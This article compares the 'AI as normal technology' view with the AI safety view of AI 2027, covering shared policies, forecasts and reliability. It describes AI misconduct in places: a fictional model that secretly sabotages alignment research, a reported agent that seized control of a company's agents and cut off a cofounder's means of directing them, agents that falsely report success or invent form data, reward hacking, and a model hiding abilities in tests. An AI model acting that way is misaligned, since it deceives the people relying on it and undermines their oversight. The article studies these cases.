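# AI as normal technology and AI safety: where the two views agree and differ on regulation, deployment and catastrophic risk

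## The two views and the terms of the debate

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) and its regulation disagree about what kind of technology AI is. On the normal technology view, AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control and whose effects will unfold over decades. On the AI safety view, advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, possibly by escaping human control, and preventing one should be the first priority of AI policy. The disagreement matters to governments because each side recommends some measures that the other considers harmful.

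The safety movement is the older of the two camps. Sceptics of catastrophic risk came together only in 2024, during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Two publications from April 2025 now represent the two views. An essay by two computer scientists represents the normal-technology view, and a scenario by a group of forecasters represents the safety view. The debate had reached a general audience by October 2026, when Ezra Klein asked on his New York Times podcast whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or something more normal, and invited one of the two computer scientists to answer (*Intelligence Isn't Power*, Klein 2026).

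### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University. Their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, had attacked AI products that do not do what their sellers promise. The essay presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool, not a humanlike intelligence. They predict that large economic and social effects will take decades, because firms and institutions have to build applications and reorganise their work before a new capability changes much. They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They argue that people should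 remain in control of AI and can do so without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Several participants in the debate accept some of these claims and reject others.

Narayanan and Kapoor count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they contrast the term with the picture of AI as a separate species with a will of its own. Some readers have objected to the word. Narayanan explained it to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview, and Mounk replied that anything on the scale of electricity still feels rather abnormal. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the advanced systems foreseen in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay would think so much like humans that the adjective would no longer fit. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) partly conceded the point in *A guide to understanding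 AI as normal technology*, writing that in an ideal world the title would have been "AI as Technology".

These objections concern the label more than the argument. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their thesis to the claim that a long causal chain separates a gain in AI capability from its effect on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. Individuals, firms and governments therefore have many places to intervene, and the speed of technical progress matters less than it seems to. They call this a weak claim that many people already hold without saying so. Much of their policy argument depends on it, though, and the claim fails if serious harm can begin inside a laboratory, before the public has access to the system.

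Narayanan and Kapoor write in the essay that governments "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses of AI as they appear. Their example is the trading curbs that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge to which automated trading probably contributed. They favour transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, and they suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. They oppose rules based on the assumption that AI will become uncontrollable, such as licences to build powerful models. Narayanan said in remarks published by the technology publisher O'Reilly that safety does not require extraordinary steps such as "pausing AI or banning open source AI".

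### "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wrote *AI 2027* (2025). Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned the group's draft into a readable story. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people before publishing it. They chose a narrative format because they think claims about the future are usually too vague to check later.

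The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026 a model called Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. In early 2027 Agent-2 makes it three times as fast, and Chinese spies steal the model. By March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because parts of research other than programming hold it back.

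The danger comes from Agent-4, a model whose training rewards success at tasks and which ends up with aims that differ from those its developers wrote down. It secretly sabotages the research that might expose this. Monitoring catches it, and a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the press. In October 2027, with a Chinese rival two months behind, a joint committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using the model. The story then has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The authors wrote the slowdown as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that starting point. They say it is not a recommendation, though they think slowing down is the better of the two choices.

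In the AI 2027 scenario, nearly everything dangerous happens inside a fictional company, OpenBrain, in models that the public cannot use. This conflicts with the claim that risk arises at deployment, unless deployment includes a company's use of AI in its own research.

The year in the title *AI 2027* was its authors' single most likely date for human-level general AI, not a firm forecast, and their medians were later. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by members of both teams published in Asterisk magazine in November 2025, gives the figures. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By November these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. A delay of a few years changes little in the underlying disagreement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, the AI Futures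 Project identified its main disagreement as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. The group expects this loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

### Terms

The joint article defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that learns, adapts and acts on its own at least as well as top humans in virtually every task, faster and cheaper. It gives the example of a system that outscores experts on programming benchmarks but sometimes fails to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, which would not be strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor use the concept with reservations. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI, on any definition, would give businesses and policymakers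 no reason to act, because the effects would still depend on how the technology spread.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 were frontier models in the autumn of 2025. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one whose developer publishes its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), so that anyone can run or modify it. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are public, so these models often come up in arguments about access.

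Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to admit that it could not finish a task, even when a false report of success would have earned a better rating. Control means limits, monitoring and fail-safes that should keep a system safe even if alignment has failed, such as requiring a program to ask a person before it deletes files.

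Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish three ways AI can cause harm. In an accident, a system fails to work as it should. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. In misuse, someone uses AI to do harm, such as a criminal who has a language model write persuasive emails to steal passwords. In misalignment, the goal that designers specify differs from the one they had in mind, so a system can cause harm without malfunctioning and without anyone intending it. Researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. Proponents of the AI safety view worry most about what the same kind of error would do in a far more capable system.

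### The range of opinion

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree on the remedy, and some want a halt. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, organised an open letter asking for a "pause" on giant AI experiments. Amber Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reckons that safety fears have taken over public discussion of AI at least once a year since. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give their reason for stopping in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2026 campaigners called a march for an AI treaty. Others favour pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without ending it.

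A more modest programme of testing and transparency would let companies set the speed of development but require them to disclose their safety measures and admit outside auditors. Kokotajlo himself has argued for such rules. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, lists among his group's work a 2024 Time article on transparency that he wrote with the policy analyst Dean Ball. Narayanan and Kapoor also support disclosure, so you can infer little from someone's support for it about how dangerous they think AI is.

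Opponents of safety laws are just as mixed. Among the opponents of SB 1047, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish companies that were protecting their interests from scholars and advocates who thought the state was overstepping its legitimate authority. A company can object to the cost of a law without holding any view on how technology spreads. Some governments resist restraint because they consider AI so important. Sinha reports that President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Racing on those terms means assuming that AI will be decisive for national power, which is much closer to the AI Futures Project's estimate than to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

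Academics who hold the normal technology view disagree about parts of it. The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing the authors' work for Jotwell in June 2026, saw the phrase as broad enough to include scholars of racial bias and state legislators who want to keep the power to regulate AI. He reads the authors as opposing only aggressive safety laws, not laws against present harms such as deepfakes. But he thinks they rely too heavily on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and say too little about the power of the companies that profit. Ohm also likes the phrase because it puts the burden of proof on those who predict something unprecedented. People who fear an irreversible disaster dispute this, because they want evidence of safety in advance. Other critics of the industry reject the phrase. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, gave a talk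 in November 2026 titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

### Accepting half of the argument

The journalist Derek Thompson holds a position found in neither text. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called the normal technology essay one of the best and wisest things he had read about AI, and he judged that the evidence supported its economic argument. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Radiologists, whom many had expected AI to displace, were growing in number and earning more.

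Thompson disagreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about safety. According to their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he pointed to AI's use in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to abilities that developers had not foreseen in their models. He concluded that AI is abnormal in this respect and that the government may have to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that he was vague about which restrictions he wanted, but they granted that his views on jobs and safety are compatible. Their forecast for jobs depends on AI spreading slowly through organisations. Attackers do not have to wait for that, so slow economic change is not evidence that AI is safe. Their case on misuse depends instead on how well society prepares and on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers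 or defenders more.

Others expect AI to bring rapid change but doubt that it will cause human extinction. Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host (not the Princeton professor), told Liron Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (2026) that he expects recursive self-improvement within a year and puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He reasons that many AI systems will compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that this will stop any one of them from taking control of the future. The philosopher Dan Williams holds a milder view. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, he told Mounk that he predicted a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution and much faster, but doubted that it would end in extinction.

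### From beliefs to policy

These cases suggest that the disagreement begins with beliefs about how quickly AI will improve and spread, and whether people can contain a system whose aims they have failed to set correctly. Those beliefs determine how much weight a person gives to catastrophe, which in turn influences the policies they choose. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion and workable controls, so they regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning one whose true probability may be zero. They would spend effort on resilience and on harms that earlier technologies also caused, such as inequality. The AI Futures Project expects self-improving systems to outgrow external controls, so it considers alignment urgent and finds a slower pace attractive.

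No step in this chain follows automatically from the one before. A person may think a disaster unlikely and still want precautions against it, or think it likely but doubt that any government could enforce a ban. The two policies also conflict. Releasing a model's weights openly lets hospitals and small firms look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them, but the release can't be undone if the model itself is dangerous.

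## What both sides accept

### The joint article

In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft based on his conversations with members of both teams. The others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views, and Asterisk published it that November as the joint article. The article lists eleven points of agreement about policy and how AI will develop over the next few years.

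Both teams write that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. When a machine takes over one task, the people who did it can usually move to another, and the parts of a job that AI cannot do will slow down the rest. Strong AGI would remove that option because it could also do the tasks people moved to. Both teams agree that if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. Much of the rest of their agreement depends on these two points.

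Much of that second claim follows from the definition of strong AGI. It matters mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful, though they think their framework might still help if strong AGI came by a slower route.

The teams differ on whether a laboratory can produce such a system that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together, so they do not expect anyone to reach it by scaling up language models in a laboratory. They think the system would have to learn from real-world use, which would limit the pace. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars took more than two decades because each round of improvement needed more driving on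 real roads, and safety limited how much of that driving developers could do.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen see today's models as forerunners of strong AGI and expect recursive self-improvement to lead from one to the other quickly. They add in a footnote that AI may stop being normal somewhat earlier if it spends a long time matching top humans at most jobs before it matches them at nearly all. A reader who commented on the Asterisk article asked about such a case, in which AI does 60 to 70 per cent of AI research tasks by 2027 and people still supply the original ideas. That world is normal under the wording of the agreement, though the AI 2027 team could cite the footnote to question this.

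### The forecasts by December 2026

Both teams thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would saturate every capability benchmark (standard test) cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, meaning that it would match or beat human experts on each one. The benchmarks range from exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) to repairs of real software (SWE-Bench). Both teams thought the forecast might hold even for ARC-AGI, a series whose name refers to general intelligence, and that a single system might reach this level on all the tests without separate tuning for each.

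The two sides disagree about what saturating these benchmarks would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what people think they do. They note that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but that the exam tests knowledge of the law far more than a lawyer's practical skills. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that high scores overstate practical usefulness but think the gap is smaller. They treat RE-Bench and HCAST, two benchmarks of research and software work, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development.

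The benchmark forecast still has a year or two to run, and it may be hard to judge. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, noted at Thanksgiving 2026 that the research group Epoch had reviewed a number of benchmarks and that some common ones had severe problems. A faulty answer key can make a system's score too low, and test questions that leaked into its training data can make it too high. Even after scores stop rising, researchers may therefore disagree about whether AI has saturated a test.

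The second forecast concerns everyday tasks. Neither team would be much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They compare AI with a travel agent, who might pick an awkward departure time but would not send you to London by mistake. An AI system might get lost on the booking site, fail to book anything and then report that it had succeeded. Systems that perform well on average can still fail in this way, and both teams doubt that AI will be dependable enough by 2029 for settings that demand very high assurance. They disagree about how long a fix will take. The AI 2027 team considers one plausible within five years and probable within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

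This forecast is very hard to refute because it only describes what would not surprise its authors. Evidence from 2026 points both ways. Mowshowitz reported that shopping through AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) had grown 80-fold in three months, from a tiny base, as the agents became good enough to help ordinary consumers. That figure measures use, and a product can spread quickly while still making bad mistakes. In the same newsletter, he quoted Sy Campos, who described an agent running on OpenAI's Astra 6.2 that took over his company's internal group of agents, froze the lead agent and cut off his cofounder's main means of directing them. This is one company's account of an unusual set-up, but it fits the pattern both teams described, in which a capable system occasionally does something no competent employee would do.

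Later events have challenged the third forecast the most. Both teams wrote that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis working with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and many people considered it the most important open question in mathematics. Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

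Outsiders checked the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that they began with the statement because a valid formal proof is worth little if it proves a slightly different theorem. Experts had already vetted the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact version. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a record of the checks on all 175,187 modules, as unwire.hk reported in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The verified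 work also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Some mathematicians nevertheless objected. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), wrote that nobody could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct, and that no human could claim to understand it or be responsible for it. A few hours later, the Lean and Mathlib communities published results that largely address the doubt about correctness, but not the objection about understanding and responsibility. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, accepted on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the proof had passed formal verification, and predicted an arduous journey to "rigorous human understanding". Mowshowitz reported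 that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which may help people understand it.

The proof is therefore very probably correct, but it is much less clear that AI found it independently. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. Alpöge gives the model more credit, saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Neal McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he did not think any human was about to find such a proof (Gulf News, *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*). Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had in fact been writing a proof of more than 900 pages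 without AI, though he says it is far from ready.

OpenAI's work on fluids may come closer to independent discovery, but outsiders have checked it less thoroughly. In September OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that govern how fluids move. Gulf News reported that two months later mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not finished checking it. A dispute over credit, in which OpenAI denied wrongdoing, also makes it harder to tell how much the model relied on earlier human work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reported that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the day of the Riemann announcement. OpenAI has also released a large batch of mathematical papers. McBurnett downloaded all the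 Lean proofs in the batch and found them internally consistent, but he did not claim to understand them. His check doesn't show whether each formal statement matches the claim in its accompanying paper, and confirming that match took expert judgement in the Riemann case.

The forecast has more than two years left, and in mathematics it now holds only if "independently" is read strictly. Few people expected this. According to the Hindustan Times article *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had thought the hypothesis would remain unproven until 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested in October that humans and AI together might prove it by 2050.

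Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a proof without an experiment. AI's proofs therefore do not test the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that new scientific knowledge will often require trials on people or organisations, and that the social cost of such trials limits how fast anyone can learn from them. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind the proofs to work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. *Understanding AI* left open whether AI's ability extends far beyond mathematics and programming.

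### The shared policies

Both sides hold that nobody has solved alignment and that evaluations of current systems often fail to detect misaligned behaviour. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, invest in alignment research and develop controls that work even if that research fails. Most of the policies they both endorse would give outsiders information or limit how much power a faulty system can have.

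Both sides would require developers of frontier models to be open about their safety measures, and both want detailed reports on why a company believes its system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want this openness because they think society adapts to AI mainly through institutions outside the companies, and those institutions cannot prepare for problems they do not know about. They also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, and complain that researchers know strikingly little about how malicious actors use AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have a more urgent concern, that outsiders would learn of a dangerous model still inside a company only if the company had to tell them.

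Both teams also want independent auditors to evaluate systems during and at the end of training. Narayanan and Kapoor have collected cases in which a developer's own tests missed a failure that looked obvious afterwards. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, behaved wildly in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for so long. An independent auditor might have tested conversations of that length. In the AI 2027 scenario, audits matter because a model may conceal its aims and a developer in a race has little wish to look for them.

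Whistleblower protection helps reveal what companies leave out of their reports. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that public databases of AI incidents draw on news stories, so they miss whatever reporters do not hear about. Employees who can speak safely help fill that gap, as the whistleblower who exposes Agent-4 does in AI 2027. Safe harbours would protect outside researchers from legal trouble when they test a company's system for weaknesses. They appeal to Narayanan and Kapoor because safety research suffers when only employees of a few companies have deep access to the models, and to the AI 2027 team because alignment is unsolved and needs more people working on it.

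Under either view, governments need technical staff. If AI spreads gradually and its social effects are hard to predict, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, officials have to notice problems early and respond quickly. They may also have to organise defences that AI companies cannot put in place themselves, such as repairs to other firms' software. If AI suddenly starts improving much faster, officials need enough expertise to recognise the change and to evaluate models relevant to national security.

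The teams also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider unreliability reason enough, since a system that usually works can still make disastrous errors in high-stakes settings. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also fear that a misaligned system could use such control to cause a catastrophe. The agreement covers only current AI, and in a footnote the AI 2027 team allows that it might make sense to hand over important decisions one day, after rigorous proof that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. By late November 2026, handing over power to AI had become a subject of active dispute. Mowshowitz described critics who accused Anthropic of planning to do so, and a long reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

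The last measure both sides support is monitoring for rapid AI self-improvement in secret. This follows directly from the AI 2027 team's expectations. For Narayanan and Kapoor it is more of a precaution, because they think outside bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, would keep self-improvement from producing superintelligence. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts improving itself. Monitoring takes relatively little effort, and the information it requires (capability trends, safety incidents, test results) is useful even if no sudden acceleration occurs.

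### Four groups of resilience policies

Seven months before the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor tried to separate policies that everyone could support from policies that depend on their own view. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute sorts resilience policies into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets, against shocks from any source. The second builds the capacity that good policy requires, through research funding, transparency rules, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public education about AI. The third prepares directly for harm, with measures that include early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they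 expect them to help whatever AI becomes.

Most of the shared policies come from the second and third groups. The joint article also includes independent audits, which are not among the essay's examples in any group.

The fourth group contains measures that help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would promote competition, partly through open-weight models, make AI widely available to defenders and spread authority across several regulators. They reason that when many products rely on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Having several developers and regulators makes a single failure less serious. Someone who expects superintelligence sees having many developers as a problem, because a government can watch a handful far more easily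 than hundreds, and any one of them might build the system that escapes control.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict. They advise governments to pursue the fourth group cautiously and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently. That advice suits some measures better than others. A legislature can merge two regulators if splitting them proves unwise, but releasing model weights is irreversible. Waiting for better evidence therefore favours the AI safety view on open weights, unless the delay leaves defenders exposed.

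### After a bad audit

The two teams do not say what should happen when an auditor finds something wrong, but they would still agree on some findings. If a company had lied about its safeguards, both teams would have reason to support a penalty, since a disclosure rule without one would achieve little. If a company had let a model run its data centres unsupervised, it would have broken the rule on critical systems that both teams accept, and both should want people to take back control. That rule is a significant concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, because it limits how a company may use AI internally, before it releases any product.

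A harder case is a half-trained model that appears to hide some of its abilities during tests, when the company has broken no rule and nobody has been harmed. The AI 2027 team expects controls other than alignment to fail as systems become superhuman, so its premises favour stopping the training, or at least keeping the model out of the company's own research, until someone can explain the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's premises favour narrower steps, such as the company restricting what the model can do and regulators keeping it out of high-stakes uses while researchers investigate.

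Narayanan and Kapoor would also object on principle to a government order to stop training. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they give licences for building certain AI models as an example. A power to forbid further training after a bad audit would work much like a licence. They could accept it if the audit showed a concrete danger that both sides recognised, but would probably reject it if the danger depended on a forecast of what the model might later become.

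Both teams believe that evaluations often miss misalignment, so even a good audit result would not settle whether a model is safe. The AI 2027 team could reasonably ask for stronger evidence of safety before a company went further. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus more on defences outside the company, which would still work if the auditor had missed something. Any law that requires audits must therefore also specify who can order a developer to stop and how much evidence they need, and the two teams have not agreed on either.

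## How quickly new capabilities change the economy

Defences outside the AI companies take time to build, so their value depends partly on how long new capabilities take to come into ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades in most of the economy. The AI Futures Project thinks AI is already spreading faster than any earlier technology, and that very capable AI would remove the remaining obstacles. By late 2026 economists had enough data on firms, software and workers to test parts of both forecasts.

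### Invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use the product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which its use spreads. For example, researchers invent the language model, a software company uses it to build a program that drafts hospital discharge letters, and one hospital decides to buy the program. Hospitals in general may then need years to rearrange duties and legal responsibility around it.

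Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, as might happen if AI took over AI research, because the stages after invention have their own limits.

Innovation is slow partly because organisations never write down much of what they know. Developers have to gather this tacit knowledge sector by sector, sometimes firm by firm, and privacy concerns limit how much they can pool. Even with general methods, developers still have a lot of ordinary engineering to do. Social media companies run their recommender systems on increasingly general models, yet the business logic, interface and other parts around the model can total about a million lines of code.

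A free product can be made available to everyone at once, but adoption still takes time because people have to change their habits and learn where the product goes wrong. In dangerous settings, buyers want proof of safety, and the law may require it. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices in the United States, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Widespread adoption can also require new company structures, social norms and laws. Developers then use experience with the product to improve it, and people have to adapt to the new version. This cycle continued for several decades with electricity, computers and the internet.

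The failure of Epic's sepsis tool in hospitals shows why caution can be sensible. Epic trained the model on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In the test records, the model could therefore pick out many patients whose doctors had already recognised the disease. But a warning is useful only before the doctor acts, when there is no prescription to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor say such errors are hard to catch in complex models with many inputs, which gives hospitals good reason to wait for trials on real patients.

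They found similar caution in about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They think safety is a major reason for this. But in all these cases an institution has to buy the system and defend its results, so they are weak evidence about tools that employees can start using on their own.

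Electricity was slow to raise productivity, though safety had much less to do with the delay. Paul David, an economic historian, found that nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were still "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little efficiency until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Workers had more autonomy in the new factories, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained people, and they could find out what worked only by experiment.

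The comparison with AI is imperfect because AI runs on computers and networks that most firms already own, so few have to rebuild anything before they start. David's account applies best to the part of the delay that came from management, because a firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is in much the same position as an early electrified factory.

### Reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a system may be able to do a task without doing it reliably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this gap between capability and reliability in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They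 ran every task five times, then reworded the instructions, made some of the agent's tools fail and asked each model how confident it was in its work.

Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, they compute (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and average this over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three out of five. The formula doesn't penalise consistent failure, because a business can plan around a task that its software always fails at.

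Accuracy improved greatly over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when the same request was reworded. Their stated confidence moved closer to their true success rate, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The newest models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, where wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

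Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample, that they tested one software set-up on each, and that a language model judged the safety results. The consistency formula also takes points away from an agent that goes from never doing a task to doing it four times out of five, although most users would consider it much improved. The results are therefore stronger evidence that unpredictability persists than that useful progress is lacking.

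Unpredictable failures matter most when nobody checks an AI agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working unsupervised. They argue that programmers took up AI assistants quickly because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. Unsupervised uses should spread more slowly.

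### A real task from start to finish

Ordinary benchmarks reveal little about how quickly AI will change the economy because, like the bar exam, they have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure real-world ability well. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because each request has a correct answer, but automating it would change the profession far less than automating the drafting of court filings, which has no single correct answer. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues add in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that developers can train a model on any task precise enough to mark automatically, which raises scores faster than general ability. But they also think benchmarks can understate AI's abilities. An agent may fail only because it is blocked by a website's check for human users, and few evaluators can afford hundreds of long, expensive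 runs.

Their alternative is CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers with differing expectations about AI give an agent one long real-world task, help it past incidental obstacles and study the record of what it did. In the first trial, they asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store. The programming was easier than the other steps, which included configuring security certificates, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and dealing with reviewers.

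An AI agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later. The researchers had to step in once, when the agent could not find login details they had already given it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which nobody noticed at the time. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and most of the rest was spent on having the agent repeatedly check whether Apple had reached a decision.

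One run isn't enough to show how often an agent would succeed, and the researchers had spent eight hours setting it up. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that messy real-world procedures will keep AI out for long. The invented phone number supports the other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because a business responsible for its paperwork could not leave such an agent unsupervised.

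### Adoption without permission

The AI Futures Project argues in its reply to the essay that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its systems and train its staff. A doctor who types a treatment plan into ChatGPT and asks what is missing can skip all of that. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and Scott Alexander, who is a doctor himself, thinks the figure is about right. It also cites a study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

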